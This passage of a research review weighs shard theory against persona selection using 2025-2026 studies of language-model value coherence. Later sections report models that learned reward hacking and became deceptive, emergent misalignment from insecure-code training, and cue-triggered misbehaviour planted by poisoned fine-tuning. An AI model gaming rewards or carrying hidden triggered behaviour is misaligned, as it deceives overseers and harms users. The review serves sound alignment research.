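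A coalition can differ from a single maximiser in how it treats gambles. Suppose one option scores 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores the reverse. To treat both values fairly, a coalition might multiply their expected scores. Either option gets 1 × 0 = 0, but a coin flip between them gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the coalition prefers the coin flip to both. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. An expected utility maximiser could never prefer the coin flip to both options, because the average of two utilities can't exceed the higher one.

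A commenter on this work thought such coalitions would be unstable, because the members might pick a leader at random and let it decide everything. The reply was that a random leader can be much worse for everyone. If a third option scored 0.7 for both honesty and kindness, each member would prefer it to an even chance of getting 1 or 0. According to the same reply, coalitions can collapse, as countries sometimes fall into dictatorship, but countries that do so tend to lose out to those that don't.

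The study's results on gambles seem to favour a single maximiser, since more capable models valued gambles closer to their expected utility. However, a gamble between $100 and nothing doesn't set one value against another, so a fair coalition could pass that test. A better test would be to offer a model a coin flip between an honest but unkind outcome and a kind but dishonest one, and check whether it preferred the flip to getting either outcome for certain.

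### The authors' silence

Sotala's comments are the only known public response to the finding from the theories' main authors. Turner, Pope, Wentworth and Ngo do not appear to have said whether it supported their views or counted against them. Turner's silence is not surprising, since he had largely stopped writing about shard theory by March 2024.

Proponents of these views have not had to choose between replies that conflict. If agentic shards have taken over, or subagents have completed a bargain, a capable model should rank outcomes in nearly the same way across tasks. If the study found coherence only because it used only survey questions, the ranking should change with the task. A theorist who keeps both replies open can explain either result afterward but will not have predicted it.

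## Experiments of 2026 that change the context, the wording or the time to reason

Two experiments published in June 2026 varied things that the 2025 survey had kept fixed. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task in which a model made a choice, while Ajayi and colleagues kept the same task but changed the strength of one feature of an option.

### The same choice in an article, a post, an essay or a script

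Trhlik and colleagues gave five language models the same pairs of options under five conditions. In four of them, they told the model at the top of the prompt that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). After the options, they told it to reason within that task and state its preference. The fifth condition, "neutral", contained only the question. The model could write a few hundred words before choosing an option. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

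In half of these choices, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of opinion, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two had more factual answers (which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). Testing five models on six questions across ten pairs of conditions gave 300 comparisons. The model's choices differed significantly between the two conditions in 37% of them, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

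To check whether this was just noise, they ran two controls on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task had shifted this model's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Rewording the instructions alone shifted them in only 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, in 8 of 150 (5%). When they repeated the main experiment with the reworded instructions, the task still made a difference in 31 of 60 comparisons (52%). These shifts are therefore unlike the reversals that Röttger and colleagues got in 2024 by asking for a model's "view" instead of its "thoughts".

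The shifts also had a consistent direction. An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini reported a built-in bias towards the richer countries of the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured how many places higher the seven northern countries ranked, on average, than the eight southern ones. On the opinion questions, Llama 70B's gap was 2.7 places in the neutral condition but only 0.7 in a vlog script, while rewording never changed the gap by more than about a third of a place. For all five models, the gap was more favourable to the northern countries than the model's own average in the neutral condition, and less favourable in the vlog. This regularity separates context-dependent values from instability, and the 2023 study of conversations about chess and jokes did not test for it. However, the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is not five independent confirmations.

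### Were the more capable models more sensitive?

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, shifted in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, shifted in 15. This looks like the reverse of the 2025 trend, in which more capable models were more coherent, though the pattern is less clear when opinion and factual questions are separated.

| Model | Opinion questions (of 40) | Factual questions (of 20) | All (of 60) |
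|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 14 | 33 |

Qwen shifted slightly more often than Claude on matters of opinion. Claude's higher overall rate comes from democracy and life expectancy, and a different answer about life expectancy hardly shows a change in values.

Counting significant shifts also makes noisy models look more stable, because a small shift is harder to detect when a model's answers are inconsistent. In the other half of the study, which ranked 50 outcomes, an outcome moved by an average of 2.7 places between two conditions for Llama 8B, the smallest model, and 2.6 places for Claude. But 12% of Llama 8B's shifts were significant, compared with 33% of Claude's. Claude's ranking was no less stable, but its shifts were easier to distinguish from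 noise. The sample of five models from four developers is also too small to establish a trend with capability.

### Stable order, unstable exchange rates

The 50 outcomes came mostly from the list in *Utility Engineering* and covered money, human lives in seven regions, animals, AI power, the model's own survival and world events. The rankings were very similar across conditions, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. This is the study's best evidence that a model keeps a core of values whatever it is writing.

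The evidence is weaker than the number suggests. For 50 outcomes, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (50 × 2,499)

where d is the number of places an outcome moves. A correlation of 0.96 leaves room for a typical outcome to move about four places. Suppose the outcomes formed five bands of ten, and a change of task completely reversed the order within every band. The correlation would still be 0.92. The list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so almost any two sets of values would agree about the bands.

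Within the bands, about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the conditions. World events were the most stable category, while human lives, animals and self-preservation were among the least stable. For the human-life outcomes, the lowest correlation between a model's rankings in two conditions was 0.42, for Qwen. For six of the seven regions, Claude ranked preventing one death there below preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in a vlog and for none in the other three conditions.

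Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. If saving a life has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2, the rate is 2. They fitted utilities separately for each condition, with "no change" fixed at zero, and compared the highest and lowest rates across the five conditions for each pair of outcomes. Averaged over the five models, the highest rate for the median pair was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for Llama 8B to 3.68 for Claude, so Claude was the most sensitive by this measure. The rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

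Some of this variation may not come from the task. Comparing the highest of five estimates with the lowest exaggerates the typical difference, and the average change between two conditions was a factor of 1.55. Rates also become unstable when a utility is close to zero, since a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 triples every rate with that utility in the numerator. The controls for rewording and temperature covered only the countries, so nobody knows how much the exchange rates would have changed if the task had stayed the same.

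Even so, the exchange rates are a problem for the idea that a model's subagents have already reached a bargain, because such a bargain should keep them nearly constant. They are less of a problem for the weaker claim that capable models rank outcomes in roughly the same order everywhere.

### Strengthening one feature in seven steps

Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" of seven versions of each, varying one feature from least to most attractive. A ladder about a generator, for example, might run from a poor one to an excellent one. The team kept 100 of the 146 ladders after people revised some and another model checked the order of the steps. They then tested preferences between each step and 30 statements from outside the ladder,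 20 times per statement.

Suppose the seven steps win 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of their 20 contests with one outside statement. The win rates are

10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90%.

This curve never falls, so it is monotonic and passes the test. If the fifth step won 9 contests instead of 13, the curve would dip from 50% to 45% and fail, even though it rises overall.

A failure can reveal a preference cycle. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. So a model might choose step 5 over step 4, step 4 over the outside statement, and the outside statement over step 5.

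Across 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting, an average of 59.5% of the curves passed. GPT-5.4 passed on 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it. Pass rates showed no trend with scale. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60% without reasoning. The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning, including the share of curves with a statistically clear trend, whether or not they contained a dip.

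| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

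One stray answer can make a curve fail, so a model whose true win rates matched the example above would fail more than half the time if each answer were an independent random draw. Ajayi and colleagues limited this problem by setting the temperature to 0, and they report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1.

A more serious weakness is that a completely flat curve passes. A model that chose the outside statement against all seven steps would get full marks even though it ignored the feature. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose curves were noticeably flat. With reasoning on, it had the highest pass rate of any model and the smallest share of curves with a clear trend.

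Every view of AI values considered so far has trouble explaining these results. A single utility function would produce no dips, apart from noise. Neither would a fixed committee, since making an option better by every member's standards can't turn the committee against it. Under shard theory, too, an option with more of what training rewarded should get a stronger bid. A shard theorist could suppose that the wording of step 5 happened to activate a rival shard, but unless they had named that shard beforehand, this would only be an excuse.

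The ladders could also help distinguish preference gaps from indifference. One step up should be enough to break indifference, whereas a gap might persist through several steps. In that case the curve would have a long flat stretch in the middle, which passes the monotonicity test.

### Does reasoning pull values together?

Letting the models reason raised the pass rate for five of the six in the table, most of all for GPT-5.4 nano. This fits shard theory and Sotala's model, since in both, planning can help competing parts work together. It also fits the simpler view that models make fewer mistakes when they think before answering.

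Part of the gain may come from flatter curves, since the share of curves with a clear trend fell for all six models when they reasoned. A model that reaches a firm opinion about two subjects through reasoning may pick the same side at every step. Ajayi and colleagues also measured how well a simple formula, using the step and the outside statement, predicted choices not used to fit it. Predictions improved with reasoning for all three GPT-5.4 models, which suggests that their choices did become more orderly, though more decisive answers would also be easier to predict.

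The gains were largest in areas where the models were already fairly consistent. On outcomes about life and species, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90%. On religion it rose only from 7% to 10%, though that category contained a single ladder. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out order a model already has rather than creating it. If reasoning resolved conflicts between shards, it would probably help most where the conflicts were worst.

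Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning may even make a model's values differ more across tasks. When they reran the utility experiment on Qwen without reasoning, the share of significant rank shifts between conditions fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. The median change in exchange rates was a factor of 1.36 without reasoning, compared with 2.33 or 2.47 with reasoning, depending on which of their tables is used.

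The country experiment gave a more mixed result. Llama 70B's choices shifted significantly in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning and in 22 with it, but the shifts were smaller without reasoning. The gap between northern and southern countries varied by about 1.3 places across conditions, compared with 2.0 with reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made the shifts larger and the answers noisier.

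These reruns changed the prompt as well as the time to think. The line at the top still named the task, but the instruction after the options was now the same in every condition. The smaller shifts may therefore be partly due to a weaker reminder of the task.

No model appears in both teams' comparisons of reasoning, so it is too early to combine the results. But if both results hold up, reasoning makes a model's choices more orderly within one task and makes them differ more between tasks. That would count against the suggestion that shards merge into one goal once an AI can reflect. If an AI's reflection only develops the considerations that the current task brings to mind, it has no occasion to reconcile them with those from another task.

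### Testing the hot mess

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues tested Sohl-Dickstein's forecast that smarter systems are less coherent. They gave models science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency between runs.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this result. The researchers therefore split the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were more inconsistent but about as accurate. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced inconsistency for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the gains that Ajayi and colleagues found. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling, whereas a larger budget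 gives it more chances to correct itself.

The effect of model size depended on the task. In the Qwen3 family, the errors of larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably.

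"Less consistent" here means that inconsistency makes up a larger share of the model's error. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.10 comes from inconsistency, and a larger one has an error of 0.08, of which 0.06 comes from inconsistency. The larger model has higher error-incoherence (75% compared with 50%) but less inconsistent error, so a company that switched to it would see fewer erratic mistakes. The results therefore better support a modest version of the forecast, that scale alone may not remove inconsistency on hard tasks, than the claim that smarter systems are messier.

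These results have little bearing on shards, because most of the tasks were not about what the model wanted. One exception was a question about being disconnected, which Sonnet 4 answered differently on nearly every run. Sotala's robot, which draws at random among competing intentions, could behave like this. But shard theory mainly predicts differences between situations, and here the situation was the same each time.

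### Results since June

In July 2026, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* reported that most of the models it covered made similar decisions when they faced the same risk repeatedly. Grok 4 varied more than the others in two of the three kinds of task. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* distinguishes coherence about economic matters from being unaffected by irrelevant details. It measures what a model prefers before it reasons and leaves open whether those preferences persist after it reasons.

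The August study *AI Revealed Preferences* made models carry out the tasks they chose, which answers the complaint that earlier choices were only hypothetical. Models choosing between a longer and a shorter version of the same job picked the shorter one more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models. Separate shards for sorting and metaphors would fit these results, but a single utility function that assigns negative value to tedium would fit them just as well.

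In September, Chawla and colleagues estimated how many separate rankings it takes to describe a model's choices. Their measure gives two equally weighted rankings a value of 2, and a 90–10 split a value of about 1.4. On moral dilemmas about a runaway car, Gemma 3 12B scored 1.9 and the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B scored exactly 1. Gemma 4's single ranking favoured children and pregnant women. Describing human answers took three rankings. The most common was similar to Gemma 4's, and another favoured doctors, executives and other people of high status.

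The change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is what we would expect if a dominant value had taken over. But it took about three rankings to describe Gemma 4's judgments of which jokes were funnier, and the newer of two Qwen models scored about 2.8 on the moral dilemmas, the same as the older one. Nobody has yet confirmed by looking inside the models that these rankings correspond to anything real. Chawla and colleagues also kept the task the same, so their results describe a mixture of rankings within one setting and can't show which setting produces which ranking.

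The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trhlik and colleagues tested no GPT or Gemini models. No known published test examines how the task affects the values of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so it is unknown whether the shifts persist in the strongest systems of late 2026.

### Writing what suits the genre

The models in Trhlik and colleagues' study may have kept the same values throughout and written what suited each genre. A person ghostwriting a vlog will choose what the presenter would plausibly say, and a pupil may choose the country that makes for a better essay. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

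This explanation fits the opinion questions well. It is less convincing for life expectancy, since vloggers and journalists should give the same figure, and it is hard to see which convention of the school essay would make restraining an AI more important than saving a life. The shifts also persisted when the prompt named the genre but the models answered without first writing anything in it.

An experiment could test the explanation by giving the choice consequences outside the text. A model could write a vlog about two charities and then, as part of the same job, divide a real donation between them. If it praised one charity in the script but split the money the same way in every genre, the genre would be shaping only its words. If the split also changed with the genre, the case for context-dependent values would be much stronger.

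Even that would not establish shard theory, because it would equally fit Trhlik and colleagues' explanation that models learn different outlooks from different sources. A loose version of shard theory could call those outlooks shards. The stricter version traces a shard to what training rewarded in similar situations, so it would need to explain why vlogs favour the Global South. No shard theorist seems to have predicted this or any other shift in the study.

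Wentworth's original committee could also explain the results. Its members might agree about nuclear war and Alzheimer's disease, which would keep the broad order stable, but disagree about how to rank lives in different regions. When the committee has to choose between options its members rank differently, it might choose according to the genre. As in the novelist example, a finished draft would help to distinguish this account from one with shifting weights, because only the committee would keep whichever option the draft already favoured in pairs whose ranking changes between genres.

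## Whether context-dependent behaviour follows training history: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Trhlik and colleagues couldn't check whether past rewards explained why vlog scripts favoured the Global South, because they had not trained the models. Experimenters who do some of the training can check explanations of this kind. If Pope and colleagues are right about how reinforcement shapes shards, someone who knows where training reinforced a behaviour should be able to predict where it will appear. This is shard theory's riskiest claim, and it would fail if behaviours regularly spread to situations unlike those in which training had rewarded them, or if training in one setting regularly erased habits learned in a very different one.

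### Chat training and agentic tasks

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to "reward hack", or earn reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. These models had also become more broadly misaligned, behaving in harmful or deceptive ways unrelated to grading. The team then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts and tested them in ordinary chat and on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, for example as a coding assistant.

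*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of the safety training. Misalignment fell to zero on the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. If 70% remained, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of agentic runs before the training would still misbehave in 28% afterwards.

This is roughly what shard theory would predict. The safety training reinforced good behaviour in conversations and changed habits from agentic work much less. But before that training, the models had carried misbehaviour from reward hacking into ordinary chat, which is harder to explain with a theory that ties behaviour to the context in which it was reinforced.

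The agentic misbehaviour may also have survived for a reason unrelated to shards. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that safe behaviour is inherently harder to carry over to new tasks because what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. Its experiments include a simulated quadcopter that must avoid risky areas and a Llama 3.2 model that works with customer records. Learners copied safe and unsafe teachers about equally easily on the training tasks, but those with safe teachers generalised much less well to new tasks.

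The effects of earlier training can also survive later training when the setting stays agentic. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), models trained first for safety and then for helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains. Neither this result nor Anthropic's shows whether the order of the two stages mattered, because testing that would require training other models in the reverse order.

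### Two goals, one after the other

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did reverse the order. They trained 298 agents with many different histories, whereas Turner's team had mostly studied one maze network with one training history. Each agent searched small mazes for an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 mazes per pair.

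Agents still valued the features of their first goal after training on a second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. The order of training had a clear effect only when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued red highly but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

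Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Every colour and shape has a weight, an object's value is the sum of its two weights, and training on a goal raises its weights until its value reaches a fixed level. Suppose all weights start at 0, the fixed level is 1, and the network learns every feature equally fast. If the goal has value *v* when a stage begins, each of its two weights increases by (1 − *v*)/2 during that stage.

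| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red cross, then blue diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After the agent trains on red diamonds, red and diamond each have a weight of 0.5, so a red cross is already worth 0.5 before the agent has been rewarded for one. Only the other 0.5 is left for red and cross to share. Goals with no feature in common don't interfere, so the order of training on them makes no difference.

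The full model also lets the network learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature change the value of another. Brown and Young compared its predictions with the agents' choices. Its error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well, at 0.153, but a version that ignored the first goal did worse, at 0.204.

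Thesis 6 on Chan's list is that values depend heavily on the path training takes. In these mazes, values depended heavily on what training had rewarded and only slightly on the order in which it did so, though Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture the effects of order. They also fitted the model only to agents with one goal and used it to predict the choices of agents with two, and it did better than both simpler versions. This is a forecast of values from training history, which shard theorists had said should be possible but had rarely produced.

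However, the study gives little support to the idea that values switch on and off. In the model, an agent's weights are the same in every maze. In about 90% of new pairs, excluding near-ties, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often, so one fixed ranking describes each agent fairly well. The agents were small image-processing networks, and Brown and Young trained only one for each history.

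### Training as the choice of a character

The main rival to shard theory for language models is the view that these models perform characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a version of this view that makes predictions about training. It proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, one asks what sort of character would respond that way.

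After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it said that the United States had 38 states. The training did not cover the number of states, so it is hard to see how a shard for bird names could produce this answer. But a model imitating a person who uses those names might give it, because that person probably lives in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain "emergent misalignment" in the same way. A model trained to write insecure code when users haven't asked for it may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, and a person who secretly plants security flaws is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways.

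Taken strictly, the two accounts disagree about at least three experiments.

| Experiment | What shard theory suggests | What persona selection suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Train a harmful behaviour in one narrow setting | Harm mostly in similar settings | Many kinds of harm in most settings |
| Then train good behaviour in a different setting | The harmful habit survives in its old setting | The good character returns everywhere |
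| Train the same harmful output, but with a prompt that makes it acceptable | The habit still appears in similar settings | No change of character, and so no wider harm |

Persona selection accounts well for why models trained on insecure code also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, and studies of the models' internal activity support this explanation. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found several patterns of internal activity that represent misaligned characters. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied similar features in four other models. They could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening a single feature, and similar interventions on misaligned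 models brought the rate back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

A shard for writing insecure code would not obviously have such wide effects. A shard theorist could reply that training had strengthened a broad shard for harming people, but this would restate the persona account unless the theorist had predicted the shard's breadth.

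### The same task or the same topic?

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how evenly harmful behaviour spreads across topics and tasks. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising), trained a separate copy of a model on harmful responses for each of the 12 combinations, and tested every copy on all 12. A response counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

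Harm spread widely, but it was usually most common when the test used the same task as the training. Changing the topic made less difference, so a model trained to tutor people harmfully in medicine was likely to do the same in finance. This supports a moderate version of shard theory's claim, because a model with a single bad character should behave about equally badly everywhere. But nobody had predicted that task would matter more than topic.

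Part of the pattern may arise because some prompts leave more room for harmful responses than others. A summary of a maths passage, for example, leaves little room for a response that is both harmful and coherent. In a related experiment, a model learned from a teacher model that had been trained to tutor harmfully in medicine. The learner gave misaligned responses 65% of the time when tutoring in medicine, but 75% of the time when giving medical advice. The rates were 45% for tutoring in finance and 26% for summaries about sport. Askin and colleagues suggest that advice and tutoring affect each other strongly because both can tell the user directly what to do.

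They also ran a version of the experiment in which no character could play a part. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences, with two acceptable answers for each task, such as the first and last steps in a sequence. They arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither had any moral content. After training on the "misaligned" answer for one combination of topic and task, the network gave "misaligned" answers more often for other combinations too, and again the task mattered more than the topic. Ordinary generalisation between similar tasks can apparently produce this pattern without characters or anything specific to shard theory.

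When Askin and colleagues tried to reverse the misalignment, the results looked more like a change of character. Good examples from almost any of the 12 combinations brought it close to zero across a wide range of prompts, whichever task had caused it. This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding that chat training left much of the agentic misbehaviour in place. The results may differ because Askin and colleagues' tasks were all single replies to a user, which are much more alike than a chat and a long coding session.

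### Harm that waits for a cue

A model that no longer seems misaligned on average may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. To look for such cases, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

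They found a larger effect with insecure code. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt told it to answer in a template that looked like Python code, the rate rose to 22%. Shard theory did well here, since the model's behaviour depended on a cue from the harmful part of its training.

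The result was different when the harmless chat came afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of harmless chat. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template. The chat training had removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the context where the model had learned it. If training changed habits only in the situations where it acted on them, far more misalignment should have remained.

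Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. Persona selection predicts no wider harm, because writing such code on request is innocent. This prediction held when the researchers asked ordinary questions, but when they presented the same questions as preparation for a class, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%, so the effect may depend heavily on the model.

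In all these cases, the triggered behaviour was much broader than what the models were trained to do. The fish model's training covered poisoning recipes but not bad career advice. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", whole characters that appear only when certain cues are present. On this view, training history helps predict when a behaviour will appear, and knowledge of characters helps predict what it will be.

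Marks and colleagues allow for a similar mechanism, a simple "router" that chooses which character the model performs. In their example, a model can perform Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case neither character would be lying. But a persona theorist who can add a router after seeing the results can explain almost any dependence on context, just as a shard theorist can explain any spread by making the shard broader.

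### How far the Assistant's preferences reach

Developers reward language models mainly for what they write as the Assistant, so shard theory gives some reason to expect the Assistant's preferences to matter less when a model writes something else. Marks and colleagues tested this with a user's message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, which the model liked, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, which it disliked. The message stopped before giving the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its training as an assistant, the same model usually gave the two results about equal odds across 50 variants of the message.

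The preference had therefore spread beyond the Assistant's own replies, although the text was still formatted as a chat. Without that format, results were mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, it continued the text as if it were a data file. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject when it received the beginning of instructions for making a biological weapon, also without chat formatting. Its aversion to serious harm seems to have generalised much further than Opus 4.6's habit of carrying out requests.

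### Whether characters have parts of their own

In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for personalities in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They gave the model a small set of texts typical of a personality, scored each weight by its size and by how active its input was on those texts, and switched off the low-scoring weights. The remaining weights formed a "subnetwork" for that personality, found without further training. On a test of power-seeking answers, their best subnetwork of Llama 2 13B matched the target behaviour 56.5% of the time, compared with 41% when they described the personality in the prompt instead.

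This supports the idea that models contain the makings of many characters before anyone trains them to use one. It doesn't show that each character has a separate mechanism. For opposed traits, such as introversion and extraversion, the sets of weights kept differed by only 0.75% to 1.34% on average, and some attempts to switch personality failed. The subnetworks also aren't shards in the strict sense, because Ye and colleagues did not trace them to past rewards.

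Other work questions whether training always selects one intact character. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that persona selection does not predict how coherent the resulting character will be. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that narrow harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, some of the spread could come from that damage rather than from selecting a villainous character.

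### What counts as similar, and what counts as a shard

To forecast behaviour from training history, a theorist has to say which situations are similar. Dubiński and colleagues found a case in which shared wording was a better guide to this than shared meaning. They trained GPT-4.1 on a few examples in which it answered as Hitler, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With it, they nearly always did when the prompt also used the training examples' distinctive format. They also claimed to be Hitler at a substantial rate when instructed *never* to adopt an unexpected character, although the rate varied widely between models. A theorist who judged similarity by meaning would have expected that instruction to have the opposite effect.

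*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) attributes many strange behaviours to accidental patterns in training data. Developers assemble this data from many sources, and a model can learn to associate a style of question with a style of answer. Some models, for example, reject true statements. They did so less often when the researchers removed training examples that rejected false statements, or added examples that accepted true ones. This evidence is valuable because the researchers changed the training history and then checked the behaviour. It is also relevant to a case that Marks and colleagues found puzzling, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then took it back. They attribute the first answer to a strong bias towards saying "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model was trying, and failing, to portray an Assistant who has this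 habit but is also knowledgeable. An accidental pattern in the training data is one possible source of the bias.

Jacob Drori has proposed letting the training process itself determine which reinforcement learning steps count as similar, by comparing the small changes they make to a network's weights. The proposal appears in a collection of short notes, *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*. A sparse autoencoder would group the steps by learning a large set of directions and rebuilding each weight change as a sum of a few of them. A shard would be one of these directions. A step could belong to several groups, so one reward could strengthen several shards at once.

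Drori had not tried this and wrote only that "maybe someone should". The main obstacle is size. In a network with a billion weights stored at two bytes each, each step takes up 2 gigabytes, so 100,000 steps would need 200 terabytes. An autoencoder with 1,000 directions would contain at least a trillion numbers. There may also be no small set of directions that can rebuild the changes accurately. Drori suggests studying only part of the network or using a compressed autoencoder, and cites evidence that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's weights.

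Drori's definition would guarantee that every shard came from past training, but not that it was active only in situations similar to that training. A researcher could test the second claim by listing the prompts that strengthened a particular direction, predicting which new prompts would depend on it, and then removing it from the network. If behaviour changed on the predicted prompts and hardly anywhere else, the result would support shard theory, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.
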